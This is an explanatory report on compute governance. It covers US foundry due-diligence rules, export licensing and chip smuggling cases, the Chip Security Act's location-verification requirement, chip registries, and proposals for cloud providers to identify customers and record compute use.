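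Approved designers are companies that a committee of several US agencies has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft and Meta. A foundry may rely on an approved designer's own statement of a chip's total processing performance (TPP). Approval does not exempt a designer's chips from other controls, so a powerful Nvidia chip still needs a licence to go to China.

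Authorised designers have not gone through the vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a group of countries that WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes as close US allies. Neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in an embargoed country, and they must agree to give the foundry information that it will pass to the government.

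The government meant this status to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would then have kept authorised status for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to decide. The bureau expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

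The list of approved packaging companies started with 24 names. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are on it, as are the independent firms ASE and Amkor. The list excludes JCET and Tongfu, the two Chinese firms among the leading independents, because companies headquartered in an embargoed country are ineligible. The bureau's stated reason is that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

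### What foundries report

Every three months, a foundry must report on the controlled chips it has made for authorised designers. The report lists the designer, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. It also includes a know-your-customer form, which covers whether the designer is legitimate, whether it is on US lists of restricted parties and whether the transaction shows warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who is paying too much. If the foundry can't resolve a worrying answer, it must investigate further before going ahead.

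The Bureau of Industry and Security placed this duty on foundries because only a few of them can make controlled chips, and they deal with a much larger number of designers and packaging companies. The case for compute regulation relies on the same reasoning. The bureau estimated that the rule would bring 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It expected the other submissions to take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each, which seems too short to vet a company that may be hiding its owner.

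The reports leave out approved designers. This makes sense for finding another company like Sophgo, since officials have already vetted Nvidia and want to know about less familiar customers. But the companies that design most of the world's AI chips are on the approved list, so officials can learn almost nothing from the reports about how much AI compute exists.

The reports also arrive late. If a foundry ships chips on 1 February, it has until 31 May, four months later, to report them. A front company in an allied country could exploit this delay, especially if applying for approval is enough to let it have chips made for 180 days. The foundry's own checks are the main protection during that time.

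### What changed in November 2026

For part of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether the duty still had legal force. The foundry rule classified chips as controlled, but a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. The Biden administration issued both rules in the same week, and *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as working in tandem. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a licence to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

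Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule anyway. He still asked the Commerce Department to settle the matter, through either guidance or a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

The department chose the second option. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule that formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule is mainly about overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers, but it also makes two changes for chip factories.

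The first is a new requirement that a foundry or packaging company get a licence to ship a controlled AI chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so TSMC needs a US licence to send dies it made for such a designer to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan.

The second change limits how companies can overcome the presumption. According to the National Law Review (2026), foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on the two transistor-count attestations for designers whose location or ultimate parent is in the country groups that already faced licensing for AI chips, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised, even if the chip is small. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the same change. Since location and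 ownership count separately, a foundry has to check both for every customer.

This prevents another company like Sophgo from getting around the rules by setting up a design company in Singapore and persuading a packaging company that its product is harmless. It also affects companies under no suspicion. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from another law firm, Holland & Knight, gives the example of designers in Israel. Israel is outside the allied groups whose companies can be authorised, so an Israeli designer of advanced AI chips faces immediate disruption unless it already has approval. None of the 33 companies on the original list has its headquarters in Israel.

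For a smaller chip designer without approved status, delay may do as much harm as refusal. The company cannot sell its product while the foundry holds its dies, but larger rivals with approved status can keep shipping. The rule therefore gives incumbents the kind of advantage that critics of licensing fear, even though the duty formally falls on foundries, not designers.

### One foundry covers most of the market

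TSMC makes nearly all AI chips outside China, so a duty on TSMC alone would reach over 90 percent of the world's supply. Ownership is less concentrated, with seven companies together holding about 78 percent. Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC also run processes fine enough to fall under the rule, but a regulator would still have to watch only about five foundries outside China.

The duty involves many more companies than the foundries. Foundries can comply only if designers and packaging companies supply information, and the US government has to vet those companies, keep its lists up to date and decide on licence applications. There are 33 designers, 24 packaging companies and an unknown number of authorised designers, so the work is closer to supervising a small industry than a single firm.

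Concentration also leaves the United States dependent on a foreign company and, in practice, on Taiwan's government. Washington can fine TSMC and restrict its access to American equipment, but most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, where American inspectors cannot enter them as they could a site in Arizona.

### Is advanced packaging a bottleneck?

The figure of about 90 percent for TSMC's share of advanced packaging covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own process, which usually places the computing dies and HBM side by side on a layer of silicon. Intel can connect dies through small silicon bridges built into the package, a method it calls EMIB. Samsung offers its own form of advanced packaging and also makes HBM.

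Whether Intel and Samsung are real substitutes for TSMC's packaging depends on how much time the buyer has. A designer that has planned a chip around CoWoS would have to redesign and retest the package before moving to Intel, and could lose much of the product's selling life. A designer starting a new chip can choose Intel or Samsung if they have the capacity. TSMC's packaging is therefore a stronger bottleneck for chips already in production than for new designs.

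Even in the short run, TSMC's packaging is a bottleneck for the market as a whole but not for every buyer. As with memory, a barred buyer may need only a small part of the other suppliers' capacity. A duty on TSMC's packaging alone would not stop such a buyer, which is why the US rule covers packaging companies in general.

The bureau chose the 24 approved firms because it trusts their statements about transistor counts. Some of them mainly test chips or package simpler ones and could not join a large AI die to HBM, so the list is not evidence that many companies can do this work.

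The Huawei case is better evidence. Moolenaar's letter describes the exports that supplied Huawei as unpackaged dies, so somebody other than TSMC must have turned them into finished processors. Huawei needed TSMC for the dies but not for packaging. This suggests that a licence requirement meant to stop such a buyer should apply when the die leaves the foundry, and that packaging companies are mainly useful for checking what the die becomes.

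### What a foundry sees and what it can stop

A foundry knows the manufacturing process, the area of each die, the number of wafers and the company that ordered them. It does not reliably know how fast the finished chip will be, and if another company does the packaging, it may not know what the finished product is. When Nvidia sells a chip to a cloud provider, TSMC has no part in the sale. When a developer trains a model on that chip months or years after production, the foundry has no information about the developer, the location or the computation.

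The foundry's power to refuse orders is much greater than its knowledge. An unapproved designer that loses access to TSMC has few alternatives, and moving a design to a rival's process means redoing much of the engineering. The foundry can also decline an order before any chips are made.

A foundry's willingness to refuse is less certain. The Sophgo orders were worth about $500 million to TSMC. If half of that was profit, a $1 billion penalty would outweigh it only if the chance of having to pay were above one in four. That chance depends on whether somebody discovers the diversion. In this case, outside researchers discovered it by opening a finished processor, after Huawei had already received its dies. The 2025 rule improves the foundry's incentives because a foundry that cannot establish what a chip is must now treat it as controlled.

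### Chinese production and other gaps

The largest gap in these rules is production at foundries they don't cover. Huawei's Ascend processors made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes dies for them, and a US reporting or licensing duty on TSMC gives no information about SMIC's output. Some Ascend processors also contain dies from TSMC, so the 6 percent figure doesn't cleanly separate the two supply chains.

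A gap of this size is tolerable in a count of the world's compute, but it matters far more for keeping AI chips from Chinese companies, because this production supplies the buyers the rule is meant to stop. Strict foundry rules also give those buyers a stronger reason to pay for more Chinese production. The United States tries to limit that production further upstream, through controls on lithography machines and other factory equipment.

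The rule itself also has gaps. Its transistor limits apply to each package, so a buyer could still connect many smaller chips in a data centre, though they would run somewhat slower and use more electricity. A dishonest designer may also obtain authorised status in an allied country. The foundry cannot prevent smuggling once a lawful chip has left the supply chain, so an approved designer's chips can reach a barred user without any violation at the factory.

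### Counting chips at the factory

Chip factories are a very good place for a government to measure how much compute is entering the world, because foundry records would include even Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. But converting a count of dies into an amount of compute takes information from several companies. For example, if a foundry ships 1 million dies, each finished chip contains two, and packaging ruins 5 percent of the chips, the result is 475,000 working chips. If each has a TPP of 32,000, twice that of an H100, they add about 950,000 H100-equivalents to the world's stock.

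In this example, the foundry knows the number of dies, the packaging company knows how many working chips came out, and the designer knows their performance. Short reports from all three would give a figure that none could provide alone. Officials could also use the reports to look for dies that left the foundry but never reached an approved packaging plant.

The existing duty does not produce such a count because it exempts approved designers. A government could change this without choosing a new point of regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already said it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packaging companies if they raise security concerns. A general count would go further and have to protect sensitive figures, since competitors and investors could learn a great deal from TSMC's quarterly output for Nvidia.

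Registries that track individual chips could use the factory's count as their first entry. Companies further down the chain would have to supply all later entries, such as a sale, a move to another country or a change of user.

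## Export licences and chip tracking at the companies that sell chips

After a chip leaves the factory, the next entry in a registry would normally be its sale. US export controls already put a licensing duty on whoever ships an AI chip abroad, and by December 2026 Congress was close to adding a duty to track chips after delivery. Nvidia makes most of the sales, so this stage looks very convenient for a regulator.

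How convenient it is depends on what counts as the market. Suppose the market includes only data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia's share has slipped from over 90 percent to 86 percent. The HHI (the sum of the squared market shares) would still be at least 86², or about 7,400, however the other sellers divided the rest.

The HHI is much lower, at about 4,800, if the market includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia accounted for about 65 percent of the computing capacity delivered in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 22 percent, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei together for 13 percent. Squaring the shares gives 4,225 points for Nvidia and 484 for Google. The other three add between 56 points, if their shares are equal, and 169, if one of them has nearly all of the 13 percent. An HHI of 4,800 corresponds to 2.1 equal-sized firms,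 compared with 1.4 for an HHI of 7,400.

Most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If Google's deliveries were 1.5 times the estimate and the other companies' stayed the same, the HHI would fall to about 4,400. If Google's were two-thirds of the estimate, it would rise to about 5,300. In both cases, and at the central estimate, a duty on Nvidia and Google together would cover 86 to 88 percent of new capacity. Coverage therefore depends less on this uncertainty than on whether the law applies to Google's chips at all.

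### Chips that never go on sale

Google designs the architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. A duty to report sales would therefore record only a transaction between two American companies, not where Google installs the chips or who uses them. If the law exempted companies that buy chips of their own design, that transaction would also go unreported, and the records would omit about a fifth of new capacity.

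A reporting or licensing duty on exports would miss fewer chips, because under US rules a company exports a chip when it ships it abroad, even to its own data centre. The duty would still miss TPUs that stay in the United States. That is a serious fault for a count of the world's compute, but it matters much less if the aim is to keep chips from barred buyers overseas.

Google is also becoming a chip seller. Epoch AI expects outside customers such as Anthropic to start buying TPUs in 2026. It estimates that the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

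These sales will bring more compute under a sales duty without any change in the law. At 2025 shares, if Google sold a quarter of its TPUs, the duty would cover another 5.5 percent of new capacity. The HHI would stay the same, because Google's share of deliveries does not depend on who ends up with the chips.

Outside sales can also lead to chips being counted twice. If Broadcom sells 100,000 TPUs to Google and Google sells them on, the two companies will together report sales of 200,000 chips. A regulator can avoid this by recording individual chips instead of adding up transactions.

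### Direct customers and final users

Nvidia often bills one company for a chip that another will run. Its financial filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers, which are often companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20 percent of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the other servers.

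Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the same arrangement to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. He testified that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the export rules but has very little visibility beyond them. He called the chain "very complicated and very vast", with "all sorts of leakages".

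A few customers can therefore account for much of a chip seller's revenue even when its chips end up with many companies. Suppose two assemblers each account for 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue. They may both be building servers for the same hyperscaler, or each may be supplying a hundred small cloud companies. A regulator would need to watch one final customer in the first case and two hundred in the second, but Nvidia's revenue figures would be the same in both.

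Sales figures by country have a similar problem. Mint's *Nvidia needs to think like a bank*, an opinion article, reports that customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, provided about 8 percent of revenue in Nvidia's latest quarterly filing. It also mentions a short-seller's claim that over 20 percent comes from chips that reach China directly or through diversion. The short-seller profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so the claim needs independent support. But the filing can't be used to disprove it, because a chip that a Singaporean company buys and later sends to China does not count as a sale to a Chinese customer.

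### How an export licence works at this stage

The exporter first works out whether the chip is controlled, mainly from its total processing performance. The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. If that combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

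The licensing duty falls on everyone who moves chips across a border, so the responsible exporter is often a company other than Nvidia, even though Nvidia may design most of the chips. If Nvidia sells chips to an assembler in Taiwan, and the assembler ships finished servers to Malaysia, the assembler has to check the second shipment.

Licensing lets the government set terms for sales that it knows about. In January 2026, the bureau said it would review sales of certain chips to China case by case, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the conditions include protecting the supply for American customers, compliance procedures at the buyer and independent checks. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China, and that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill in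 Congress, would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation there for at least 18 months.

The licence requirement is much weaker against a buyer who gives a false destination. Until November 2026, most sales of AI chips to companies in Malaysia or Singapore needed no US licence. If the buyer then sent the chips to China, that shipment broke the law, but no official had examined the original sale.

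### What the smuggling cases allege

The largest American case so far illustrates how the buyer of a server can differ from its final user. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro. They allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Diario TI notes that this figure covers purchases and that the indictment gives a separate figure for diversion, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent.

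Complete servers cost roughly $35,000 to $50,000 per GPU, according to prices Epoch AI has collected. At those prices, the $510 million in alleged diversions would buy 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, and the full $2.5 billion in purchases would buy 50,000 to 71,000. Treating all the purchases as smuggled would overstate the alleged diversion about fivefold.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to send 74 servers to China.

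The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a better test of what a seller can do once it doubts a customer. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation and the authorities have disclosed no charges. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says Singapore's own investigation ended without action against it.

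Nvidia's block on Megaspeed doesn't seem to have stopped its hardware from reaching the company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that more than $800 million worth reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has not explained how. Its earlier sales to Megaspeed went through hardware partners, so it may have blocked the customer in its own system but not in theirs. Deliveries to Malaysia would not by themselves show that any chips went on to China.

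Nvidia has few people to check its customers. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Nvidia also owns stakes in some of the cloud companies that buy its chips, which gives it a reason besides revenue not to turn them away.

Depending on one dominant seller can weaken the regulator too. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* describe a call in summer 2025 from Nvidia's general counsel to the official in charge of export controls. They claim that in the following weeks investigators had to send any request to Nvidia through that official or get his approval, and that this rule applied to no other company. The sources don't establish that the call led to the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security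 says it enforces the law "strictly by the book". But an agency that gets most of its information from one company has few alternatives if that company is slow to cooperate.

### How much compute smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The low end is close to the amount Epoch AI finds in indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. That is about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. At the high end, smuggled chips would make up about 57 percent of China's total.

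The range is wide because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected and how much of the allegedly diverted hardware reached China. No single type of record can settle this. A September 2026 report by C4ADS, a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI. Prosecutors allege almost 40 times that amount in one case over a few weeks.

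Other estimates are no more precise. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, according to CNAS's announcement of their paper, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives 140,000 as the estimate for that year. That figure is the number of chips in one year, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's total, which is in H100-equivalents.

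The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of* converts this to 1.5 million to 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, by assuming that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. A whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so if the estimate covers whole sites, the number of chips would be about half as large. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips behind its estimate.

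Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. Smuggling, like Chinese production, therefore matters much less to a global count than to an attempt to limit China's supply.

### A registry that follows each chip

Export licensing does not track chips after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international chip registry to fill this gap. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so officials could see how much compute each company and country holds. Each chip would need a unique identifier that is hard to remove or copy.

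Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make a related argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors who only look for data centres may miss a hidden one, and they can't tell from the sites they have found how many chips are elsewhere. But fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. If inspectors count the chips there and track them, they can detect a secret data centre because its chips will be missing from the known sites.

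The argument depends on keeping the registry complete after the chips leave the factory, when assemblers, resellers, cloud companies and scrap dealers in many countries have to supply the entries. If both parties had to report each transfer, as under a value-added tax, the registry could keep a chip under the seller's name until the buyer confirmed its arrival, which would give the seller good reason to press the buyer for confirmation.

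A new registry would also have to deal with the millions of chips already in use. Owners could declare them, but many chips would have no reliable factory record to check the declarations against. This problem would shrink quickly if sales kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of new AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that rate held steady, the world's total stock would double in the same time, so nine months after a registry opened, about half of all AI compute would be in chips it had tracked from the start.

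### Comparing shipments with declared inventory

The registry's main use would be to compare what suppliers shipped to a company with what that company still has. Take a hypothetical cloud company that has bought 120,000 AI chips:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the company by all suppliers | 120,000 |
| Still in transit | −5,000 |
| Returned as faulty | −3,000 |
| Resold to another registered owner | −12,000 |
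| **Expected inventory** | **100,000** |
| Declared in data centres | 84,000 |
| Declared in warehouses | 10,000 |
| **Declared inventory** | **94,000** |
| **Unexplained difference** | **6,000** |

The difference is 6 percent of the expected inventory. The company may have counted on a different date or failed to record some returns, so the difference doesn't prove smuggling. With only totals, officials could ask for an explanation but would struggle to check it. If the registry has serial numbers, they can ask for the 6,000 chips by serial number.

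Inspectors also need to check that the declared chips exist, though they need not examine all 94,000. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These are small numbers for a data centre, but the inspectors must choose the chips themselves and be free to examine them. Huang testified that Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site.

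Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's inventory shows why officials need a second source for the first line of the table. Nvidia visited 12 facilities in three countries and declared in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. But Bloomberg analysed trade records and found that Nvidia's figures left out 50,000 chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Nvidia then told Bloomberg that it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list denied having any of Megaspeed's hardware.

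Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025 for about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost about $2.2 billion, which gives a sense of the size of this gap. Nvidia's explanation may be correct, but if the seller's list is incomplete, an inventory can match it perfectly and still leave out chips.

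Comparing countries' trade records can show where to look for smuggling, but it is less precise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at $40,000 per GPU, it would be 80,000 chips. Differences in how the two countries value and classify goods could explain some of the gap, and Epoch AI says only that the data is consistent with smuggling.

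Errors in global chip counts can be larger than the number of chips smuggled. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership total, which was about 1 million H100-equivalents too high because some of Oracle's chips had also been counted under "Other". That error was larger than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling into China. A regulator would be much more likely to find diverted chips by comparing records company by company.

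### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make a chip's location part of the conditions for exporting it, but would not create a public registry. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

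On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that the bill had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence package every year for more than half a century. The final text was not yet public, so the details here come from earlier versions and press accounts.

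The bill would impose two main duties. The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for verifying the location of advanced AI chips before a company exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chipmakers would have to notify the government of credible information that chips may have reached prohibited users. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose the location requirement, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. If the final text keeps that deadline and the president signs the bill in late December, the requirement would have to be in place by about the end of June 2027.

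The reporting and location-check duties depend on each other. A seller that only has to report what it learns has a reason not to look for missing chips. Regular location checks would produce evidence of missing chips even if the seller would rather not know.

Companies would have several ways to comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements by the companies, and signals that a chip sends when it is online. A sworn statement makes lying a legal risk but does not show where the chip is. An inspection shows where it is, but only on the day of the visit. With signals, a regulator can check as often as it likes, but the chip needs a network connection, which some secure sites do not allow.

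### How a chip can show where it is

The signal method researchers discuss most relies on the time a message takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, which recent GPUs can already produce, and the server measures the delay.

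No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 300 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres. Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is more than 1,800 kilometres away, so the chip is not in any Chinese province.

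A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, or it could be next door on a poor connection. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A tracking system therefore needs landmark servers near the places where companies install chips, and a follow-up procedure for chips that fail the test for innocent reasons. It also has to protect the secret keys that prove a chip's identity.

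Country-level accuracy is enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not to confirm that it is still in the building where the buyer promised to put it. A company would therefore need other evidence to show who has the chip.

### The dispute over whether tracking is feasible

The SIA (2026), the trade association for American chipmakers, opposes what it calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warns that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA, CTA, CTIA, the Cybersecurity Coalition, SIA and TechNet asked lawmakers to have technical experts, including those at the US standards institute NIST, evaluate the options before Congress requires any of them.

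This objection is strong against a rule that would force every company to redesign its chips within six months, but weaker against a bill that also accepts inspections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, stresses that the bill prescribes no particular technology and allows periodic on-site audits, so sites without an internet connection could still comply. The concern about trust remains either way, because foreign customers may not want equipment that regularly reports its location to an American company.

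Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements. His account conflicts with the industry's public position. According to Infobae's report of the interview, he said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia belongs to the SIA, but Foster's recollection of a private conversation isn't enough to show that the association misled anyone.

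The technical evidence supports Foster better than the conversation does. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with him that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Infobae reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found that the signal method was the cheapest option.

Nvidia itself then announced, on 30 November 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies each chip's location and authenticity. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the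 company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, but the tracking still covers few chips. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5 percent of even that older total. The requirement also leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use, and the 100,000 chips may belong mostly to customers with nothing to hide.

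Nvidia can enforce the rule strongly because most cloud companies want its next generation of chips, and it can refuse to sell to those that won't install the software. This works less well against a front company that plans to place one large order and disappear. A legal requirement would also cover AMD and other exporters, and it would prevent Nvidia from quietly making exceptions for valuable customers.

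If location tracking shows that a chip is in the wrong country, the seller can report it, refuse further orders and perhaps withhold technical support, but the chip will keep working. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. His early plans in 2025 included similar rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

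An operating licence would let the government refuse permission at any point in a chip's life, instead of only at the sale. Mistakes would also do much more harm, because an error in the licensing system could shut down a hospital's servers or a lawful competitor's data centre. Foreign governments would have to accept that the US government could switch off equipment they had paid for.

A barred user can rent a chip remotely even if the chip has a valid licence and is in the correct location. The cloud provider, not the chip seller, has the record of that rental.

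## Proposals for cloud providers to identify customers and report large training runs

After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American cloud providers, which had no duty to verify who those customers were. Two papers did much to make cloud providers the favoured point of regulation, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked on both.

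### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their proposal on banking rules. American banks have to verify who their customers are, find out who owns them and report suspicious activity. Cloud providers would do the same for customers who use a very large amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023.

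Once a customer was expected to cross the threshold, the provider would check its incorporation papers, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25 percent. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government, for example because the source of its money was unknown.

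This is mostly a reporting duty, but Egan and Heim would also require companies on the Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign parties, to get a licence to rent compute above the threshold. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because it would push them towards Chinese chips or other countries' clouds, where the United States could no longer monitor them.

They also saw the cloud as a more precise point of control than chip sales. A buyer can combine many small chip purchases into one large cluster, but a cloud provider can see a customer's use growing and cut it off.

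The history of banking suggests that such a duty needs enforcement from the start. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

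*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the proposal from checking customers' identities to four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records how much compute each customer used. As a verifier, it checks what customers claim about themselves and their work. As an enforcer, it limits or ends their access.

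Suppose a developer declares that it is training several models, each too small to report, but the provider's records show that tens of thousands of connected chips have been running steadily for three months on what looks like a single job. The provider would ask for an explanation, refer the case to the regulator if the answer is poor, and suspend the account if the regulator tells it to.

Providers are more ready for some of the four roles than others. They already keep the necessary records and can close an account at any time. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They can verify a customer's identity and the approximate size and type of a job. But they currently can't confirm which data a customer trained on, or block a particular model, without reading the customer's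 code or data.

When developers also have to report, the strongest reason to involve cloud providers is that regulators can check developers' reports against the providers' records. A developer knows far more about its own training run but may have reasons to understate it. The provider's records are less detailed, but they come from a different company.

### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they already collect.

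| Type of information | Examples | What it helps to establish | How easily a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Fairly easily |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Total compute | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Electricity use, traffic between servers | Total compute and type of work | Possible, probably at some cost in speed |
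| Chip measurements | How busy the processors and their memory are | Total compute and type of work | Possible, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and data | Training data, model design | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers do not normally look |

Cloud providers' most dependable records are the ones they use for billing, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Their records of customers' identities are much less reliable, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to catch a barred company renting through a front company.

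### From chip-hours to training compute

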